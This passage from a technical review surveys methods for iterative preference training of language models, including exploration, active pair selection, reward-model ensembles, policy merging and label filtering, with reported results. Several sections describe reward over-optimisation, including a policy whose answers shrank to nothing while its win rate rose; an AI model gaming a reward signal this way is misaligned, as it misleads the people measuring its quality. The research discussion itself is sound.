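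Early public accounts of large models describe much larger mixtures. According to Xiong and colleagues, Llama 2's developers started in 2023 with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons, collected about 1.4 million of their own during training, and kept the open-source ones in the mixture throughout. If the coverage coefficient were 20, the open-source comparisons would have been worth about 75,000 new ones, or 5% of the number the developers collected. Like Anthropic in 2022, they refreshed their data roughly every week. To make the two responses in a pair differ, Anthropic drew them from models at different stages of training, and Llama 2's developers also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is.

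### Responses that no labeller gets to see

The estimate of how much fresh feedback old data can replace assumes a learner that deliberately tries uncertain options. Standard iterative DPO collects labels on whatever the current policy writes, with no mechanism for seeking out such options. If the starting policy gives an excellent response once in a million attempts, a round of 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of including it. In the other 98% of cases, even perfect labellers cannot help because they never see that response.

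Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can delay learning enormously. They construct a problem with only two possible responses and a reference policy that rarely gives the better one. If $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, is below about 0.087, there is a substantial chance that online DPO stays well short of the best policy for at least

$$\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

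rounds of one pair each. At $\beta=0.05$ that is only about six rounds, but at $\beta=0.01$ it is about 134,000. A lower $\beta$ permits a larger departure from the reference policy, so the best policy can rely on a response that the reference almost never gives.

Real models are less constrained than this example, because they generalise. Labels that reward a clear explanation on one prompt can make clear explanations more likely on others, including prompts where the model had never written one. The result applies most directly to behaviour unlike anything in the labelled responses, such as an unfamiliar proof technique.

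Drawing more samples is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't go far. Choosing the best of eight responses can make a given response at most eight times as common, so one in a million becomes at most eight in a million. Xie and colleagues instead change the training objective. Their method, XPO, minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where the first term is the DPO loss summed over all labelled pairs, the responses $\tilde y_i$ come from the reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. The second term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already tends to write. That probability has to go somewhere. The DPO loss holds the policy to the labels collected so far, but it puts little restraint on responses unlike any in the data, so those become more likely. Once the policy writes one, a labeller compares it with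 a response from the reference policy. If it is good, the label reinforces it, and if it is bad, the label pushes it back down.

This strategy is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Xie and colleagues prove that with it, the error after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. Whereas the earlier coefficient $C$ measures the coverage of an existing dataset, $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best *possible* dataset could cover all these policies. The starting policy's coverage does not enter. In the two-response example, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, and the exponential delay disappears.

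$C_{\text{cov}}$ could still be enormous for open-ended text, since it can grow with the number of possible responses. The proof also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the objective, which no one can guarantee for a neural network. With exploration, the starting policy doesn't already have to be likely to produce the good response, but exploration cannot make an unstructured search through all possible texts efficient.

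In practice, the benefit has been modest so far. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds on an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, using a separate preference model as the labeller.

| Round | DPO, length-controlled win rate | XPO, length-controlled win rate | DPO, Arena-Hard | XPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.27% | 22.14% | 19.2% | 18.7% |
| 2 | 23.68% | 24.65% | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 27.33% | 29.35% | 24.9% | 27.2% |

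XPO finished about two points ahead on both benchmarks, but the researchers caution that rerunning the training can change either score by 3 to 4 points. Ordinary iterative DPO that picked the best and worst of eight responses scored 31.7% and 23.1%, so XPO beat it on only one of the two benchmarks. The starting model could also presumably write decent answers to most of these prompts, so a starting policy that almost never produces the desired behaviour would be a better test of exploration.

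The remedy also depends on why the good responses are missing. If training on the seed data suppressed them, the SFT model may still write them fairly often. XPO draws one response in every pair from the reference policy, which was the SFT model in this experiment, so labellers would keep seeing responses that the seed data had discouraged. If the SFT model never wrote such responses either, developers have to find them through exploration or supply examples from another source.

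## Choosing which response pairs people should label

People can label only a small share of the responses a policy writes, so active selection tries to choose the pairs whose labels will improve the model most. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and a formula scores each unlabelled pair by how useful its label should be. People label the highest-scoring pairs, and the policy trains on them. The seed data still affects these rounds, even though their labels are new, because the scores usually come from a model trained on the seed data.

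### How to score a pair

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed two scores that are easy to compute with DPO. The first is the predicted margin, $|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$, where $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward. The second is predictive entropy, which measures how unsure the policy is about what to write. To estimate it, they sample $N$ responses to a prompt and average their negative log-probabilities:

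$$H(x)\approx-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log\pi(y^n\mid x).$$

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use gradients instead. A gradient lists how much a response's reward would change with each of the model's parameters. Subtracting one response's gradient from the other's gives a vector $g$ for the pair, and the rule picks the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1}g},\qquad V=\sum_i g_i g_i^\top,$$

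where the sum runs over pairs that already have labels. A pair scores highly if its reward gap depends on the parameters in a way that few labelled pairs do. To keep this affordable, they compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers, and they scale it to unit length because the rule would otherwise favour short responses. Another option is to measure how much an ensemble of models disagrees, which *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) combines with a measure of prompt variety.

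The table applies the three scores to three invented pairs. In this example, gradients have only two directions, and earlier labels have made $V$ equal to 10 in the first and 2 in the second.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards | 1.0 and 0.9 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 1.2 and 0.4 |
| Margin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Model's confidence in the winner | 52% | 88% | 69% |
| Entropy of the prompt | 42 | 90 | 65 |
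| Gradient difference $g$ | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient score | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

A small-margin rule selects pair 1 for labeling, a large-margin or high-entropy rule selects pair 2, and the gradient rule selects pair 3. Labeling pair 3 increases $V$ to 3 in the second direction, so a near-copy of pair 3 would then score only 0.58.

Researchers disagree about which margins to look for. Some favour small ones because a label is most informative when its outcome is hard to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's information about the reward gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 for pair 1 and 0.10 for pair 2, provided the model's confidence is accurate. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also favours near-ties, and proves a bound on the number of labels needed that depends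 on how difficult the problem is.

Muldrew and colleagues favour large margins, because correcting a confident mistake produces a large update. In DPO, the weight on pair 2 would be 0.88 if the labeller disagreed with the model and 0.12 if the labeller agreed. On pair 1 it would be about 0.5 either way. The average update is therefore larger on pair 2 only if the model's confident predictions are wrong more than half the time. The argument also fits their experiments poorly, because they restarted training from the initial model after each batch of labels, when every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Large-margin pairs may have helped for a different reason, such as containing clearly different responses that are easier to label correctly.

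### When a poor seed misdirects the search

Suppose the seed data taught the model to favour long answers, and pair 2 sets a long, wrong answer against a short, correct one. The model is 88% confident in the wrong answer, so selecting pairs with small margins would miss the pair that exposes the fault. Selecting pairs with large margins would include it, but would also include pairs on which the model is confident and right. Selecting by entropy would find the error only by luck, because entropy doesn't measure preferences.

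A less obvious weakness of the gradient rule is that the matrix $V$ records which kinds of pairs have labels but not whether the labels are correct. If seed pairs count as already labelled, ten wrong labels about length lower the score of similar pairs roughly as much as ten right ones would. The rule is designed to find gaps in coverage, so it can miss a consistent bias in the labels.

A seed that is merely too small causes a different problem, because it produces scores that carry little information. Muldrew and colleagues started without preference labels and found no clear difference between selection rules after the first 128 labels. When those first pairs were selected, the policy was still identical to its reference model, so every implicit reward was zero and the margins gave no way to rank the pairs.

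A very small labelled set can bias the selection of what to label next, which work on image classification calls the cold-start problem. *Consistency-based Semi-supervised Active Learning* (2019) suggests this may have happened when it started with 50 labelled images. But starting with 100 gave better results than starting with 150, because images labelled before selection begins also use up the labelling budget. The method in *Making Your First Choice* (2022) outperformed random selection by choosing a varied first batch.

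Evidence from outside the model can reveal its confident mistakes. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics and physics questions, where a model can give consistent answers across eight attempts and still be wrong. They took questions that the labeller had already confirmed the model answered correctly, and requested labels for the consistently answered questions least like these. On grade-school mathematics, the winning answer was wrong in 83% of the pairs chosen this way, compared with 70% when they chose the least consistent answers from the same group. The method needs some trustworthy labels for comparison.

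### Active selection against random pairs

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, ran the broadest comparison with random selection. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, all open models, on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's HH data and general instructions from UltraFeedback. For each task, they fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses from 10,000 pairs, then ran 625 steps of online DPO with fresh labels, or about 10,000 labelled pairs per run, judging by the batch settings. Their active rule, which follows Muldrew and colleagues, selects the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest margins.

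The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. Each judge supplied the labels and was also used to measure the final win rate against the SFT model. To check for lost ability, Oh and colleagues measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge with three random seeds. The table groups these combinations by judge.

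| Judge | Combinations | Active selection had the higher win rate | Average difference, active minus random | Average accuracy fell by over 9 points (random / active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 | −4.5 points | 2 / 1 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 | +0.5 points | 3 / 2 |
| Beaver | 3 | 3 | +7.5 points | 1 / 0 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | −7.6 points | 0 / 0 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 combinations, and led by about two points on average. Active selection looks harmful with GPT-5 judges, though Oh and colleagues describe its benefit as negligible. When the full GPT-5 labeled the pairs, Qwen2.5-7B had a win rate of 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with actively selected ones, so the selected pairs produced a policy no better than the SFT model. The standard deviations across seeds were only 0.1 and 0.9 points, respectively.

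General ability fell mostly because of occasional collapses. For Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge, random selection lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. About the same figures would result if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost nothing. In one example with this model and judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%. Active selection had large losses in three combinations, compared with six for random selection, but with only three runs per combination, this is weak evidence that active selection protects a model.

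Active selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds per cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. It saved no human labels here, though the extra time would have mattered little if it had saved many.

Oh and colleagues attribute the result to the strength of modern pretrained models. They argue that such a model already has most of the abilities it needs, and that preference training mainly adjusts its style. Its own responses are varied and relevant enough that almost any sample of them teaches this adjustment. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the strength of pretraining while holding the rest fixed. It also implies that active selection should make no difference, so it cannot explain why active selection did worse with every GPT-5 judge.

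### Two methods that did beat random selection

Lin, Verma and colleagues tested their gradient rule on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, using summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions. In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 possible pairs, and a reward model labelled the 50 pairs the rule chose. They compared the rule with random selection, Muldrew and colleagues' method, and APO, which assumes that reward is linear in known features.

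Lin, Verma and colleagues report that their rule gave higher average rewards than the baselines across models and datasets. They plot the gains as curves but give no summary figure, and in one case the methods ended with about the same reward. They expect the differences to shrink with larger models and very noisy data. The large-margin rule did well in the first round on Llama-2 but later did worse than random selection. They argue that as the model improves, more of its confident predictions are correct, so labels that confirm them add little.

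Their theory only partly supports the gradient rule, because it bounds the error in a predicted reward gap for very wide, fully connected networks, and language models are transformers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers have not fully studied how well such local approximations work for reward models.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) give the clearest case with real seed data in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with offline DPO. The resulting model generated eight responses to each new prompt, which gave 28 possible pairs, and PairRM labelled the chosen pairs. Choosing the pair with the smallest margin worked better than choosing one at random, and choosing the pair with the largest margin worked worst. The ranking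 was the same when they chose among prompts, and it held in evaluations with both PairRM and GPT-4.

The most helpful labels were those on small-margin pairs, which the policy ranked correctly about 55% of the time, close to chance. It ranked large-margin pairs correctly 61–63% of the time. More labels did not always help, since adding the remaining 5,000 pairs after training on the 15,000 with the smallest margins lowered the win rate.

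Over three rounds of 5,000 labels, small-margin selection kept improving the policy, while random selection helped for a round or two and then made it worse. Yang and colleagues also tried three ways to spread 30,000 prompts over the rounds, all using small-margin selection.

| Prompts per round | Win rate, PairRM | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
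| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

One recommendation is to spend more of the budget early, because a better early policy writes better responses for later rounds to label. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weak. Each GPT-4 figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and PairRM rated splitting the budget evenly slightly higher.

### Why the results differ

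Much of the disagreement comes from testing opposite rules under the same name. Oh and colleagues selected pairs with large margins, a rule Yang and colleagues had found to be worse than random selection for a policy that had already had preference training. Muldrew and colleagues saw gains from large margins, but with at most 768 labels and models of about 0.8 billion parameters. Over nine random seeds, the win rate on film reviews with 256 labels was 82%, compared with 76% for random selection, but with 768 labels the lead was only two points. Selecting large margins may help while a model is still often confidently wrong, but Oh and colleagues trained well past that stage. Their result is strong evidence against this rule but much weaker evidence against active selection in general. They partly acknowledge this by listing their use of a single rule as a limitation.

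The starting model also affects how much the selection method matters, mainly through how much the model still has to learn. Xu and colleagues compared random selection with three active rules over four rounds of 300 labels. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-4B began at 88% accuracy and the four methods finished within 1.0 point of one another, while Llama-3-8B began at 24% and they finished within 4.8 points. On physics questions, the same Qwen model began at 36%, and random selection reached 44% while the best active rule reached 52%. But a low starting accuracy does not guarantee a large difference between methods. Llama began at 5% on competition mathematics, and the four methods finished within 2 points of one another.

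Changing the candidate pool can even reverse whether small or large margins work best. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew responses from 30 models of very different sizes and used the pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO. Random selection raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the most uncertain pairs raised it by only 0.016, while two rules that favored large differences in quality raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. In a pool this varied, a large predicted gap is usually a real one, and the winner may be better than anything the policy could write. When one policy writes every response, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the real gaps are smaller and a large margin mostly reflects preferences the policy already has.

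Some of that gain needed no human labels. Pairing a large Qwen model's answer with a small one's, and assuming the large model's was better, raised the score by 0.137. However, reward models trained on these pairs did much worse than those trained on random pairs.

Active selection did worst with the strongest judges in Oh and colleagues' experiments, so noise in the judge does not explain why it failed. The choice of measure may explain some of the successes. For long answers, Lin, Verma and colleagues labeled pairs and scored the results with the same DeBERTa model that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge. Oh and colleagues found that policies trained on that model's labels could win over 90% of comparisons while losing general ability. Lin, Verma and colleagues did not measure general ability. They used far fewer labels, so such a loss is less likely in their runs, but a higher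 reward from that model is limited evidence of better answers.

None of these studies varied the quality of the seed data. Only Yang and colleagues started from a policy already trained on preferences, and they used one fixed set of 10,000 examples. Lin, Verma and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning Gemma-2B on two different sets of example answers. They then compared three preference datasets, and the one that gave the first model its lowest win rate gave the second model its highest. The starting point can thus change which labels are useful, but this experiment used no seed preferences.

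Researchers could test this directly by flipping or biasing some of the seed labels, then comparing selection rules using accurate new labels. Until someone does, developers who distrust their seed data have good reason to label some pairs at random. If the seed data has made a model confidently wrong on 10% of pairs, a random sample of 200 should include about 20 of them, while the 200 pairs with the smallest margins may include none.

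## Deciding which labels to trust: ensembles, uncertainty and repair

Rechecking a random sample of labels can show that something is wrong with a dataset, but not which of the other labels to distrust. Developers can rarely afford to recheck them all, so most remedies rely on warning signs in the models, such as several reward models disagreeing about a response. Other remedies involve checking the responses themselves and dropping or replacing the bad ones.

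### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ that $k$ reward models give a response:

$$r_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{var}}=r_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\left(r_i-r_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

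The last formula subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with $\lambda$ setting its size. The table applies all three to invented scores, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sound answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B, an off-topic answer | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| C, a padded answer | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

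The mean ranks B above A because model 1 scores B far too high, while the other two rules rank A higher. But all three rules rank C first because every model overrates padding by about the same amount.

The worst-case and variance rules also work only if the models score on the same scale. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so one model could add 5 to every score for a prompt and never give the lowest score. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

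Coste and colleagues tested ensembles on deliberately noisy labels. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between them in place of people. In one version of the dataset, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels. They then trained five small reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, and used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. The ensembles improved the final true score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

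With noisy labels, mean scoring still led to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true score falls. The other two rules avoided it. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which limited the policy's improvement.

Disagreement among the five models started much higher when the labels were noisy. Training the policy against their mean score raised disagreement about 2.5-fold, probably because the policy found responses that one or two models overrated. With the variance penalty, disagreement rose by only about 20%.

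### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

An ensemble might not have prevented the collapse of Zhang and colleagues' policy after they flipped 45% of the seed labels. In the earlier example of 500 seed pairs, that flip rate gives evasive answers a majority over direct ones by chance nearly one time in three. Every model trained on those 500 pairs learns from the same accidental majority, so the models will probably all make the same mistake.

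Splitting the data would expose the problem. If five models each received a different 100 of the pairs, all five majorities would agree only about 8% of the time, compared with about 90% for unflipped labels. But each model would have less data, which is why Coste and colleagues gave every model the full set.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much shared pretraining matters in reward models. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models with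 the same pretraining shared more errors and tended to overrate one another's top choices.

Ensembles of separately pretrained models produced better policies than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. But the policies had some faults whichever ensemble was used. Those tuned for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused a stock answer format. Varying the pretraining cannot remove a fault that comes from the preference labels.

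This is less favourable than Coste and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation when choosing among sampled responses. Their setup could not reveal a consistent labelling bias, because the same reward model supplied both the labels and the true scores. If that model scored padded responses higher, they counted as better. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and judged the policies partly with a separate language model.

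### Averaging the policies from earlier rounds

It is also possible to average models' parameters instead of their scores. In standard iterative DPO, each round's reference model is the policy from the round before, so if that policy has learned from wrong labels, the next round starts measuring from a faulty point. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, build the reference from all the policies so far:

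$$\theta_{\text{ref}}=\sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta_t,\qquad \alpha_t\ge0,\quad \sum_t\alpha_t=1,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters of the policy from round $t$. They freeze those policies and learn only the weights $\alpha_t$, choosing them so that the merged model prefers the winning responses in a set of preference pairs. An extra term discourages putting all the weight on one policy.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. After each round, a larger reward model ranked the policy's new responses, and the researchers reversed a share of the resulting preference labels. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

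| Round and reference model | No flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped | 70% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, SFT model | 58.2% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| Round 2, latest policy | 62.0% | 61.5% | 55.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| Round 2, merged policies | 66.1% | 62.9% | 57.4% | 51.3% | 48.5% |
| Round 3, latest policy | 63.9% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Round 3, merged policies | 70.8% | 68.4% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 46.4% |

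With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the standard method got worse in the third round, while merging kept improving. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information, and both methods did about as well as the SFT model. With 70% flipped, most labels are wrong, and merging only slowed the decline.

Merging's third-round advantage was 6.9 points with no labels flipped, 8.7 with 10% flipped and 5.7 with 30% flipped. Since merging helped about as much on clean labels, it probably steadies training in general rather than cancelling label noise. Learned weights also did better than a plain average of the policies. With 10% of labels flipped, they reached 68.4%, compared with 63.7% for the plain average and 65.9% for robust DPO.

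Each round was freshly labelled, with new random errors, so the experiment doesn't show how merging affects a fault in the seed data. A consistent bias might even skew the merge, because the weights favour whichever policy best fits the preference pairs. If those pairs reward flattery, that could be the most flattering policy.

### Estimating uncertainty with dropout

*Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces UPO, a method intended to find the unreliable pairs in self-labelled rounds. UPO trains a policy, a reward model and an estimator on the seed data. The estimator takes a prompt and two responses and predicts whether the first response is really better.

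In each round, the policy writes at least four responses to each new prompt and the reward model ranks them. UPO keeps only pairs whose winner ranks in the top half and whose loser ranks in the bottom half, so six responses give at most nine pairs instead of 15. The estimator then judges each remaining pair ten times with dropout switched on. Dropout disables a random part of the network, normally only during training, so each pass uses a slightly different model. If pass $t$ gives probability $p_t$ that the label is right, and $\bar p$ is the average over $T$ passes, the uncertainty is

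$$B=H(\bar p)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T H(p_t),\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

$H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, which is highest at $p=0.5$. UPO samples pairs for training with probability proportional to $(1-B)^\mu$, so a larger $\mu$ favours pairs with low uncertainty more strongly. The table shows four invented pairs with $\mu=1$.

| Predictions over ten passes | Uncertainty $B$ | Relative chance of selection |
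|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0 | 1 |
| 95% five times, 5% five times | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 1 |
| 5% every time | 0 | 1 |

The formula rightly penalizes the second pair. But it treats the third and fourth as fully reliable, even though the third is a toss-up and the estimator is confident that the fourth is mislabeled. This happens because the formula measures whether the passes agree with one another, not with the label. The reward model's earlier screening presumably removes many such pairs.

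UPO also reweights the pairs it selects, using a loss that mixes the given label with its reverse. The published formula probably contains a misprint, because it puts at least half the weight on the reversed label, the opposite of the stated aim.

The experiment started from Zephyr's SFT model and about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model changed as follows:

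| Policy | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the seed data | 66.40% | 1,298 |
| UPO, round 1 | 69.94% | 967 |
| UPO, round 2 | 71.53% | 1,148 |
| UPO, round 3 | 70.21% | 1,162 |

The first round added 3.5 points while answers got shorter, so padding does not explain the gain. The later changes are about the size of the sampling error, roughly 1.6 points. Against GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 9.12% after DPO to 13.04%. It reached only 10.84% when Wang and colleagues trained on every generated pair without the estimator, and 12.70% when they kept the estimator but dropped the reweighting. Selecting pairs therefore accounted for most of the improvement over training on every pair. Gains in mathematics were tiny, from 88.5% to 88.9% on grade-school problems and from 55.8% to 56.3% on competition problems.

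Taking the pair with the largest reward gap for each prompt, as West-of-N does, might have worked nearly as well as uncertainty sampling, and it needs no uncertainty estimator. On sets of 200 pairs with known answers, uncertainty sampling lowered the share of wrong labels by more than 20% compared with random selection, but by only about 3% compared with this simpler rule.

Wang and colleagues argue that the estimator avoids the reward model's tendency to confirm its own mistakes. It can catch some of them because it compares the two responses side by side. But it starts from the seed-trained policy's network and learned from the same seed labels. If those labels consistently favour long answers, all ten passes are likely to favour them too.

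### Weighting labels by confidence

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) take a more direct measure of doubt, the gap between two scores. They train a small language model as an explicit reward model on part of a preference dataset, have it label the remaining pairs, and multiply each pair's DPO loss by

$$C=2\,\sigma(r_w-r_l)-1,$$

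where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the small model's scores for the winner and loser. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, a gap of 2 gives 0.76, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a label with chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong gets weight $1-2\varepsilon$, the same factor by which flips shrink a preference margin.

In the main result, a model trained this way from 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, while ordinary DPO on all the labels scored 69.7%. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rates the trained model's response above the SFT model's. A lead of 0.6 points from a single run could easily be chance. The 20% is also at least 14,000 pairs of Anthropic's data, seven times the seed in SPA's main experiment.

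The results with 30% of the labels are more convincing. The weighted method beat DPO trained on all the labels in seven of eight comparisons across two model families, by an average of 2.4 points for OPT-1.3B and 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. It lost the eighth, with OPT on the combined helpful and harmless data, by 2.0 points.

Such labels beat human ones, which is surprising because the small models agreed with people only about 65% of the time. One possible reason is that training averages out individual raters' mistakes. The comparison may also be uneven, because each policy first had supervised fine-tuning on the responses its own labeller preferred, so the fine-tuned models used as baselines may have differed between methods.

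The small model's confidence in its labels does seem informative. When Afzali and colleagues trained on only the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, OPT averaged 70.0%, compared with 66.7% when it trained on all the small model's labels without weights. For Qwen, the figures were 66.9% and 60.8%. Weighting every pair did better still, and it avoids the need to choose a cutoff, which varied between datasets.

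### When confidence tracks correctness

If the small model has enough data to learn the recorded probabilities exactly, randomly flipping seed labels at a rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies every weight by $1-2\varepsilon$, so clear pairs still outweigh close ones by the same ratio. With less data, the small model also learns accidental patterns. OPT-125M agreed with people 60.4% of the time when trained on 10% of the labels and 64.8% when trained on 30%.

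Confidence is misleading when the small model has a consistent bias. Suppose the model has learned to prefer longer answers, and a fifth of the unlabelled pairs contain a long, wrong answer and a short, correct one. If the model gives those pairs an average weight of 0.9 and the others an average of 0.3, the biased fifth supplies 43% of the total weight, compared with 20% if all the labels counted equally. Weighting by confidence would then do more harm than treating all the labels alike.

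The small model can also be confident without good reason when responses are unlike the training data. Afzali and colleagues looked at cases where the model disagreed with the human label. In one low-confidence case, both responses were "You're welcome", and the pair rightly got a weight of 0.03. In another case, a user asked for help dodging taxes. One reply told the user to download something from a browser, and the other recommended a website. Neither made much sense, yet the pair got a weight of 0.9999. Such unfamiliar responses may become more common as the policy changes over several rounds.

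### Dropping pairs with poor responses

Some correctly labelled pairs contain only poor responses, as in Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) remove such pairs during training. They first train a reward model on the preference data. Before each pass through the data, the current policy generates one response to every prompt. If the reward model scores this response above the pair's preferred one, they remove the pair permanently.

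"Filtered Direct Preference Optimization" tests its filter using a high-quality dataset, whose preferred responses were the best of 16, and a low-quality one, whose preferred responses were the better of two. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO trained on an even mixture of the two matched ordinary DPO trained on the high-quality data alone. A second test kept Anthropic's original responses for 25% of the data and replaced the rest with responses from the SFT model. GPT-4o preferred the filtered policy to the SFT model 62.8% of the time on helpfulness and 94.4% on harmlessness, compared with 54.3% and 89.1% for ordinary DPO. These are averages over three runs with standard errors of at most 1.5 points, so the gains are well supported.

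The filter is stricter than it looks. A preferred response that would beat the policy's attempt 70% of the time has only a 17% chance of surviving five passes, and less if the policy improves along the way. This strictness did no visible harm here. When Morimura and colleagues required a clear margin before dropping a pair, results generally got worse.

Although the method targets poor text, it should also catch some flipped labels, since a flip marks the worse response as preferred. But the reward model learned from the same pairs, so if they favour long answers, the filter will discard good short ones. Dropping a pair also doesn't add a good response where the data lacks one. If both replies to a harmful request are bad and the policy can't write a better one, the filter will probably keep the pair.

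### Replacing bad examples instead of training on preferences

Faults can enter even earlier, through the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) examines training in which both these examples and the later comparisons are unreliable. A small model wrote the example answers, a classifier built on that model made the comparisons, and a larger model learned from both. In the setting with the most detailed results, Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on grade-school mathematics.

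After fine-tuning, the larger model did better than its supervisor but also copied some of the supervisor's errors. DPO on the unreliable comparisons then brought little or no improvement. Ye and colleagues trace this to the KL penalty. With a weak penalty, the policy fits the incorrect comparisons. A strong penalty prevents this but keeps the policy close to the SFT model, which has copied the supervisor's errors. When the comparisons were always correct, DPO with a weak penalty improved the model.

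Their alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to repair the examples. Each round runs as follows:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on, so that it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
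4. Replace existing answers that lose, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the most confident verdicts.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model again on the repaired dataset.

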